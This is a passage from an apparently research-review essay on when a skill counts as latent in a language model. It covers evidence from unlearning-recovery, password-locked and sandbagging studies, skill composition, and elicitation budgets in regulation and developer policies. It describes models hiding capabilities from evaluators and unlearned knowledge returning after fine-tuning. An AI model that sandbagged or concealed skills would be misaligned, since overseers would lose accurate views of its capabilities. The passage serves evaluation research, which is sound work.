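Untrained networks also contain computations that adaptation can reuse. The random middle layers in Zhong and Andreas's transformers helped to add numbers, and they would have given the same outputs for the same internal inputs before any training. Taken literally, the reuse criterion makes addition latent in an untrained network, so the objection still holds.

One could count only computation the network performs on ordinary text. This would exclude the random transformers, because they needed specially trained embeddings. But the early OLMo checkpoint could produce some writing systems only with examples in its prompt, so one would have to decide whether such prompts are ordinary, which again raises the problem of what counts as a "reasonable" prompt.

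A better response is to apply the same narrow kind of adaptation to the pretrained network and to an untrained one of the same design. Skills that it brings out equally well in both then don't count as latent in the pretrained network. The OLMo experiments come close to this comparison, with a barely trained network in place of an untrained one. After one billion tokens of pretraining, the shift adapter raised average accuracy on the 17 tasks from 0.28 to 0.30, the score for always giving the most common answer. After the full 3.9 trillion tokens, it raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.72.

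Comparing the pretrained network with a random one also requires a limit on the adaptation, because the random network can add too once its embeddings are trained. The comparison also doesn't exclude the arbitrary cipher if pretraining makes letters easier to read from the hidden states, since the shift adapter could then learn the key more easily in the pretrained network. An evaluator would still have to check whether the adapted network handles letters that were missing from its training examples.

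## Does training on one part of a skill bring out the rest?

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on one part of a skill, and the model also improves at another part. If the training examples contained no information about the second part, the model must already have had it. The letter cipher correctly fails this test, because half of the key doesn't reveal the other half.

This reply also restricts premise 1, but it does so by denying the adaptation access to the test answers. The adaptation can still use any number of examples and change every weight. Training computes new weights from the old weights, the examples and some random choices. If these together hold no information about the test answers, the new weights can't hold any either, and the network will do no better than chance. Swapping in the weights of a network that already gives the right answers violates this restriction,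 because those weights contain the answers.

### Facts that don't reveal one another

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed the cleanest version of the test. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a network. If a model stops answering questions afterward, it may have lost the knowledge or merely stopped showing it. To tell which, they collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. Knowing the dates of a hundred other events doesn't help someone tell whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They made a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights unlearn a set of such facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others.

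Their measure, the recovery rate, is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods they tried, as long as the method did little damage to the model's other knowledge. Unlearning had therefore hidden most of the facts without removing them. The rate overstates the recovery somewhat, because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is four fifths of the way from 25% to 60%.

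Historical facts might still be related in ways nobody noticed, so Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the model on invented people with random birth years. After unlearning by two of the three methods, the recovery rate for these birth years was below 35%, not much more than guessing would produce. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They also retrained a model that had never seen the birth years. Its best score on the held-out ones over several attempts was 31.2%, probably above the 25% expected from guessing because of luck.

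A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that if a network hid each fact in a different place, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. They tried to make a model hide some birthdays while still giving others, by teaching the birthdays to the first half of the network's layers and then changing only the second half. Retraining still raised the model's accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%.

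### Leaks between training and test

Improvement on held-out facts is evidence that a model already knew them only if they are independent of the facts it was trained on, and a data set can fail this condition without anyone noticing. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found this problem in a widely used collection of facts about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before the collection existed, on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors. It then did significantly better on held-out questions, although facts about one invented person should reveal nothing about another. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to accidental patterns in the questions, which the model could have used as shortcuts.

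A shortcut of this kind would help even a model that never learned the facts, so it is useful that Deeb and Roger retrained such a model on the birthdays. Doing the same for historical dates is much harder, because any capable pretrained model has already learned many of them.

Feng and colleagues also found that the result can depend on the answer format. After retraining, some unlearned models did about as well as the original when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the full answers. They recommend that evaluators test in several formats and state how much information their method could have put into the model.

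An exact name is much harder to guess than the right letter out of four. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model unlearn ten of the invented authors, then asked it for an author's full name given the place and date of birth. They compared retraining on other questions about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, with retraining on questions that asked for the names of different authors. With one common unlearning method, applied for 50 steps, the questions about the same authors never brought the unlearned names back, even though those questions could contain the names. The questions about different authors brought them back after a few steps of training.

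If retraining had taught the model the names, we would expect the opposite result. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had mainly suppressed the standard wording of the answers, "The full name of the author is…", and had affected the names much less. Retraining on the same wording restored it, and the model then produced the names again. When the researchers paraphrased the questions before unlearning, the names no longer came back after 50 steps of retraining. This kind of unlearning may remove the names, or it may only prevent this kind of retraining from recovering them.

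Training on one field can also restore a model's knowledge of a quite different one. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on biology texts restored a model's unlearned knowledge of computer security, and vice versa, while ordinary encyclopedia text restored neither. It tested both fields with multiple-choice questions, so a shared shortcut could account for some of the gain, but the biology texts can't have taught the model much about attacking computers.

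### Unlocking one skill with another

Greenblatt and colleagues ran a similar test on skills. They fine-tuned their password-locked models on good answers, without using the password, and measured how much of the hidden performance came back. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs and solving mathematics problems, a single good answer was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. The researchers suggest that a whole program gives the model more information than a one-letter answer and is harder to memorize.

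They also locked one model on both programming and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on 512 good answers from only one of them, and both skills came back. Training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others just as well, while results varied more across the subjects of a general-knowledge test. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others even when each had its own password, though those locks were weaker to begin with. Solutions to programming problems contain very little geometry, so the training must have changed whether the model used what it already knew.

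In another experiment, the training answers came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B, though usually well short of their performance with the password. They may already have had the skills that Llama 7B lacked, but a network trained on partly wrong answers can also beat its teacher by learning the rule behind the right ones, provided that the mistakes follow no pattern of their own.

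Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made models that are harder to unlock by using circuit breaking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that this method trains the network's internal states, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden skill in both the ordinary locked models and the new ones, while steering failed. On programming, only fine-tuning worked on the new models. An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that the new models lacked the programming skill, although the password brought it out.

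*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) raises the possibility that even these models are easier to unlock than models that underperform on purpose because of goals they developed in training or their own reasoning about the situation. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their models were trained on the hidden skill, which probably made it more prominent than a naturally hidden skill would be.

### When training and test share a rule

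The parts of most skills are related. A child who learns to add from a few hundred sums can do sums she has never seen, because they all follow the same rule. Networks that start from random weights can do this too. Zhong and Andreas's fully trained transformers did it with sums modulo 199, though nobody had hidden addition in them. When a skill follows a rule, good teaching should produce success on new cases, so that success can't by itself show that the skill was latent.

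The argument about information explains why. Facts like the random birthdays meet its condition because the training examples give no information about the test answers, but sums don't meet it, since every correct sum is evidence about how to do the others. Deeb and Roger accept this limit on their method, and give programming as an example of a skill for which it would be hard to find training and test items that give no information about each other.

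Some skills have nearly independent parts, so an evaluator can train a model on some parts and test it on others. In translation, learning the French for "horse" doesn't reveal the French for "spoon", though both words follow the same grammar. If a model is fine-tuned on sentences that use a few hundred words and can then translate sentences that use quite different ones, it learned those words before fine-tuning. For the cipher, the evaluator has to hold out letters rather than sentences.

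### A comparison network that lacks the skill

When no such division is possible, the evaluator can give the same training examples to a network known to lack the skill. If that network improves just as much, the examples alone could have taught the skill. If it improves much less, the first network must already have had something that helped.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers. They made the networks unlearn some unusual photographs of airplanes, and accuracy on these fell to about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the remaining photographs raised it to nearly 100%. A network trained from the start without the unusual photographs stayed at 50%, which suggests that the recovery wasn't just ordinary learning from the other airplane photographs. When the unlearned photographs showed typical airplanes, the unlearned networks and the comparison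 network behaved much alike, since a network can recognize a typical airplane without having seen that particular picture.

The comparison doesn't always favour latency. In *UNO* (2025), image generators relearned a class of pictures they had supposedly forgotten. For photographs of faces, they produced more of the missing class than a generator that had never trained on it. For handwritten digits they produced less, so the return of some digits would have been no evidence that the networks still knew them. (Each figure came from a single run.)

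The best experiment on a skill that follows a rule is by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one network on all four operations of arithmetic and another on addition and subtraction only. They then trained the first to imitate the second's outputs until the two behaved almost identically and neither could multiply or divide. Finally, they trained both on the same multiplication and division problems. The first network learned much faster than the second at every learning rate they tried. A third network, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs, was about as slow as the second.

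Under Premise 1, multiplication would be latent in all three networks. Yet only one learned it quickly, even though all three gave nearly the same answers before the final training. The reason had to be in that network's weights. The experiment doesn't show whether those weights held a complete procedure for multiplication or only useful pieces of one.

The password experiments include a rougher comparison. To produce weak answers for the programming task, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, on a strong model's solutions to about 380 problems, a tenth of their set. It still programmed badly, whereas the locked model recovered most of its skill from one or two good solutions. But Pythia-1B is much smaller than the locked model and was pretrained differently, so it lacked much more than programming skill.

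An untrained network has the same disadvantage in an extreme form, because it can't even read. A pretrained model may well learn a new cipher from fifty sentences and their enciphered versions while an untrained one learns hardly anything, even though neither had the key beforehand. A good comparison network should therefore have everything the tested model has except the skill. Lee and colleagues could build one because their networks were small. To build one for laboratory planning, a developer would have to find and remove everything relevant in the pretraining text, then pretrain a large model again.

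An easier approach is to choose training examples that make the task obvious to a person but could never teach it to an untrained network. Twenty English book reviews, each marked 1 or 0, are enough to show a reader that 1 means the critic liked the book, but far too few to teach a network English, let alone French. If a model fine-tuned on them also marks French reviews correctly, it must already have been able to tell praise from criticism in French, and the examples only indicated which skill to use. Choosing such examples isn't enough, as the cipher shows, because fifty enciphered sentences would also be clear to a person and useless to an untrained network. The test must also vary something the examples kept constant, as the French reviews vary the language.

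A failure on such a test is harder to interpret because the format of the examples matters. Feng and colleagues found that unlearned knowledge usually returned after fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. Examples in another format might therefore bring out the skill even if the evaluator's did not.

### Facts that must be learned one at a time

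A network gains almost no knowledge of some facts from training on others, whether or not it already partly knew the untrained facts. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, studied the codes that medical databases assign to terms, such as HP:0001251 for "ataxia". They asked a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights for each code 50 times, with random sampling, and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one answer was right. The database has 18,961 entries, so a model picking codes at random would have given at least one right answer for about two of the 800 terms in the study. The reported results imply that the Llama model did so for about 60.

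When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 400 codes from a second database, it learned only 22 of 379 others that it had previously got wrong. Nearly all of those 22 were among the 40 or so terms for which it had shown latent knowledge. Even among those terms, most codes did not appear without direct training. Deeb and Roger's model recovered far more, probably because unlearning had suppressed all its facts in a similar way, and retraining on some of them lifted the suppression from the rest. The medical model's memory of each code was weak rather than suppressed, and training on one code did not strengthen its memory of another. A fact can therefore be partly latent and still fail the generalization test.

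The model did learn the two groups at different speeds. When the researchers trained it on all 800 codes from the first database, it learned the codes of which it had latent knowledge in an average of 2.9 passes through the data, and the others in 11.4. After 20 passes it had learned 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second. In the first group, it sooner learned the codes that had appeared more often in the 50 samples. It also generally learned codes and terms that are common in medical sources more quickly, but latent knowledge still more than doubled the rate of learning after the researchers allowed for this.

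Deeb and Roger had warned that learning speed is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the number of training steps alone doesn't show whether a network is recovering a fact or learning it for the first time. Developers can also use methods designed to slow fine-tuning. An easy baseline for the medical codes would be to shuffle some of the codes among the terms, so that pretraining could not have supplied the pairs, and train the same model on them. If it learned the shuffled pairs as slowly as the real pairs that showed no signs of latent knowledge, about 11 passes would be what this model needs to learn a code from nothing.

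## Does a difference of degree answer the objection?

Like nearly every measurement so far, the medical model's learning speed is a matter of degree and doesn't settle whether the skill was latent. Evaluators can count the bits, examples, weights or attempts that separate a network from a skill, and the objector can accept every count. He will say that every learnable skill is some distance from the network, so "latent" can only mean "within a certain distance", and nobody has specified that distance.

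Some researchers report the distances without separating latent skills from skills that must be taught. Others set a cutoff between the two for a stated purpose. Still others think the boundary already exists, because eliciting a skill and teaching one are different processes.

### Costs, budgets and kinds

Vergara-Browne and colleagues come closest to reporting only the program length needed for each score. They call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if a program of at most b bits brings it to the score δ, but they decline to say which values of b and δ would make an adaptation superficial. The best argument for leaving this open is that a verdict on whether a model has a skill discards information. Olmo3-32B needed a far longer program to reach 78% in school mathematics than to reach 72%. With a limit of 10,000 bits, an evaluator would report that the model has the skill at the lower score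 and, as far as anyone has found, lacks it at the higher one. The two lengths are more informative than either verdict, and people who disagree about the limit can still agree on them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't propose giving up the word "latent", but someone satisfied with lengths and scores would have little need for it.

Those who prefer a budget can point to the phrase "within walking distance". It has no sharp boundary and depends on the walker and the time available, but it doesn't cover every town on a continent just because someone with enough months could walk to any of them. Li and Liu treat a model's capabilities similarly. They call accessible support a diagnostic concept, with no single correct way to estimate it, and they say that a behaviour outside it is not "impossible forever", only out of reach for the present model, budget and training process. The main argument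 for naming a budget is that many decisions are yes or no. A developer has to release a model or hold it back, and can't use a curve to decide without first choosing which point on it matters.

Donoway and colleagues hold that elicitation and teaching have "qualitatively distinct scaling signatures", which suggests a difference in kind. A reinforcement learning experiment in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) gives this view some of its best support. The problems used arithmetic on eleven numbers with scrambled names. Some asked for the result of a series of steps, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers taught one copy of a small Qwen2.5 model to reason forward through the steps, another to reason backward, and a third to use either method at random. All three scored about 80% on short problems.

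Each copy then received the same reinforcement learning on longer problems. The copy that knew both methods reached 95.7%, while the forward-only copy reached 58.3% and the backward-only copy 50.8%. On problems that asked for the starting number, the forward-only copy scored about 11% before and after this training. The copy with both methods learned which one suited which problem within about 40 training steps, and kept getting better at using them for much longer. Choosing between two known methods does look like a different process from learning a missing one.

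Li and Liu's formula also gives no sharp line between the answers that reweighting can and can't produce in a real language model. In the formula, the adjustment that fine-tuning must make to an answer depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability in the training examples to its original probability. If the original probability were zero, the logarithm would be infinite and no reweighting could produce the answer. But softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero.

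### A skill behind a random password

Suppose a developer locks a model's programming skill behind a password of 128 random bits, written as 32 characters. The effort needed to unlock it depends on what a person has.

| What the person has | How to unlock the skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The password | Type it | 32 characters |
| Access to prompts only | Guess | Up to 3.4 × 10^38 attempts |
| The weights and some good programs | Fine-tune | Perhaps a few examples |

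Trying every password at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10^19 years. Fine-tuning avoids this search by making the model give its good answers without the password. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of a hidden programming skill with a single good solution. A longer password would probably have made little difference, because the solution only has to show which kind of answer the task requires.

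An evaluator who reports only how much each method requires can report all three amounts, but they are in different units, and guesses can't be converted into examples. The list could also grow indefinitely. For example, someone could add that swapping in the weights of an unlocked model takes no examples and no guesses. To keep the list useful, the evaluator has to decide which methods belong on it, so this approach needs a restriction on adaptations just as much as setting a budget does.

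A budget must specify the kinds of access allowed as well as the amount of effort. A skill that takes only a little fine-tuning to produce can be within reach of anyone who can change the weights, yet out of reach of anyone who can only send prompts.

The signature of learning also gives a sensible answer here, because the model needs very little from the examples and so shows the pattern of elicitation. A stronger lock would change that. A system could contain an ordinary network and the encrypted weights of a second network that is an expert programmer, which it decrypts and runs when the prompt contains the 128-bit key. If the encryption is sound, examples of good programs don't help anyone decrypt the weights, so fine-tuning has to teach the ordinary network to program almost from the beginning. The learning curve would show teaching, even though the expert's weights are in the system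 and can be brought into use by a key far too short to contain the skill itself. The skill is as latent as any skill could be for someone who has the key, but is in effect absent for everyone else.

### Having the parts

Skills built from simpler ones raise a different difficulty. One can build every digital circuit from copies of a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. Any capable language model can work out what a NAND gate does. If having the parts of a skill were enough to have the skill, such a model would have every skill that a computer can perform, and the objection would apply again without any appeal to training.

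Part of the answer is that the arrangement of the gates contains information. In a circuit of a thousand two-input gates, each input can come from up to about a thousand places. Specifying the connections therefore takes up to about 20,000 bits, and someone who knows only how a NAND gate works has none of that information. Similarly, a model could have learned every technique in a laboratory manual but not which ones to combine to make a particular substance.

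But a prompt can supply the arrangement, so the question becomes whether the model can carry it out. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with 25 small functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing repeated letters. They gave the functions meaningless names, such as func_16, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it could apply each function from its name alone. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers, and tested it on combinations of functions left out of this second stage.

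When the second stage used only single-function problems, the model got about 90% of those right, but less than 25% of problems with one function inside another, and almost none with three or more. Errors that build up from step to step can't easily explain this, because a model that applied one function after another with 90% accuracy at each step would get 81% of the two-function problems and 73% of the three-function problems right. When the second stage used two-function problems instead, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although the model had never been trained on combinations of that length.

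Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model learned a new skill, and the change in its mistakes supports this. Before this training, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its answers to three-function problems, for example by analysing only one function. Afterward it never did, and most of its remaining mistakes came from applying a single function wrongly. The ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Practice on string combinations raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, but only in a model that had already learned the basic steps of Countdown. But some of the gain from the later training may have come from undoing a habit of looking at one function, since the first stage trained the model on single functions alone and Llama had presumably seen many nested functions in pretraining.

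Other experiments also show that having the component skills isn't enough. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models on operations such as inserting an item into a list. On tasks with separate branches that had to be merged, models trained on single operations did those operations nearly perfectly, but their performance on the whole tasks soon fell to almost zero as the tasks grew. Training on whole tasks generally preserved or improved performance on the single operations. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately almost always failed on problems that needed both.

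Researchers disagree about whether rewards alone can teach a model to combine its skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that reinforcement learning brought no improvement on chains of three to five small problems, even though their model could solve each kind of problem separately. Rewards extended the skill to longer chains only when the earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. The group describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The most likely explanation is that the two groups started reinforcement learning on chains of different lengths. Yuan and colleagues started with two-function problems, which their model already solved some of the time, while a model that starts with longer chains may never produce a success to reward. The two groups also used different tasks and models of different sizes. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports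 a similar pattern on chains of four string functions. Accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. Supervised training on combined examples first brought it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

It is also unsettled how well supervised examples work by themselves. Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained on its own correct solutions to two-function problems scored only 15% on new ones, compared with 64% with reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar gap for a small Llama model on unfamiliar combinations. The model scored 10.5% after supervised training on combined problems, and 36.9% when it learned the parts first and then trained with reinforcement learning.

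The ability to combine skills also comes in degrees. *Composition-RL* (2026) used chained mathematics problems, where each problem after the first needs the answer to the one before. Without training on chains, a model with 4 billion weights solved 40% of three-part chains and one with 14 billion solved 70%. Training on two-part chains raised these figures to 69% and 80%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that the shape of a combination matters as well as its size. In Countdown, models learned to split the work evenly between two subtasks before they learned long, lopsided chains.

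These results are hard to reconcile with the view that elicitation and teaching are two separate kinds of learning. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the model from before reinforcement learning nearly caught up with the trained one on two-function problems as the number of attempts per problem grew to 1,024, so by Li and Liu's definition the training had mostly elicited a skill. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead widened from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, which looks like creation. The same training run produced both results, with the same rewards throughout. If we specify a number of attempts, we can simply say that training enabled the model to solve longer combinations within that number.

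The budget must again specify the permitted tools. A few lines of code could call the model once for each function, feeding each answer into the next call. If each call were right 90% of the time, this would solve about 73% of three-function problems with no further training. The program chains the functions together, which is the one thing the model couldn't do, so anyone who can write the program can have the skill. An evaluator who tests the model alone and one who tests it with such a program may therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same weights.

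### Who sets the budget?

If the budget determines whether a skill counts as latent, whoever sets the budget has considerable influence over the answer. Safety rules and developers' own policies mostly base it on the resources of people who might misuse a model.

The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI), a category that includes the leading language models. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines model elicitation as systematically enhancing a model's capabilities so that evaluators can measure the full range that "can likely be attained". "Enhance" covers both bringing out a skill and adding one, so the limit on which capabilities count comes from the word "likely". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix requires companies that sign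 the code to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, and to match both the expected use of the model and the capabilities of potential misusers. Its examples include fine-tuning, prompting, extra computing time, tools, and scaffolding, which is software built around the model.

A developer may also comply with the underlying law in other ways. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the law's rules for these models took effect in August 2025 and that the European Commission would begin enforcing them a year later.

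The threats the code defines include outsiders comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to one million euros on an operation. This budget is for attacks on a developer's security, not for elicitation, but it shows that regulators can state a budget precisely. Security also affects elicitation, because a thief who obtains the weights can then fine-tune them.

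Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective July 8) sets some thresholds by who is using a model and how much money is involved. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Another covers models that could help a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, to develop new weapons of this kind. For the second group, the policy's industry-wide recommendations also cover stolen or modified weights. A threshold for automated research counts a model as able to replace the company's research scientists only if its cost is within a factor of five of theirs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) similarly aims its evaluations at what the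 adversary in the company's threat model could extract from a model.

A budget that describes the misuser's knowledge can exclude skills that a limit on money or examples would let in. A model could learn the letter cipher by fine-tuning on a few sentences, which almost any limit on money or examples would allow. But only someone who has the key, or has obtained enciphered sentences along with the originals, can supply the training pairs, so the cipher is out of reach if the budget describes a person who has neither. Similarly, if fine-tuning a model on a weapons skill takes a thousand expert protocols, a person with an undergraduate degree usually can't write them, though that person could do the fine-tuning if twenty ordinary textbook questions were enough.

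None of these descriptions specifies a number of bits or training steps. Somebody still has to estimate what a team with a few million dollars could do to a model, and the developer who does this has an incentive to assume the team is unskilled. The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods limits this somewhat, because the developer can't assume that attackers will use only simple prompts. But the state of the art changes, so a verdict needs to include its date as well as the budget it assumes.

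### When the weights are public

A developer that keeps the weights private controls many of the ways the model can be adapted. It can refuse to offer fine-tuning, limit the number of attempts, and close accounts that appear to be guessing passwords. The 128-bit lock is then very strong, and unlearning may also hold if prompting is the only way to try to recover the knowledge. Once the weights are public, a single good example may be enough to open the lock. Anyone with a list of similar facts can also repeat Deeb and Roger's retraining, which restored most of the historical facts a model had unlearned.

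The ability to share updates also changes whose resources matter. The first person to bring out a dangerous skill may need expert data and a great deal of computing time, but once that person posts the update, everyone else only needs to download it. The 13-number update that Morris and colleagues trained would fit in a text message. A developer who plans to publish weights should therefore consider the most capable person likely to share an update, not just the typical misuser.

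A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back when somebody invents a better method of adapting the model. Li and Liu warn that a behaviour out of reach today may not stay there, and this is much more serious for a published model, which people can go on adapting for years. A company with private weights can repeat its tests as methods improve and tighten access if the results change. People who download public weights will have different budgets, so the developer has more reason to look at the whole curve of cost against performance, including the parts that nobody can afford yet.

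Public weights also make teaching easier, since an attacker with enough data can train a new skill into any suitable model that is already available. Whether the skill was latent in the newest release then matters mainly because it affects how much easier that release makes the training. If an older public model would need 50,000 expert examples and the new one needs 50, publishing the new model removes most of the obstacle. If both need 50,000, the release changes little, even though an attacker could teach either model the skill.
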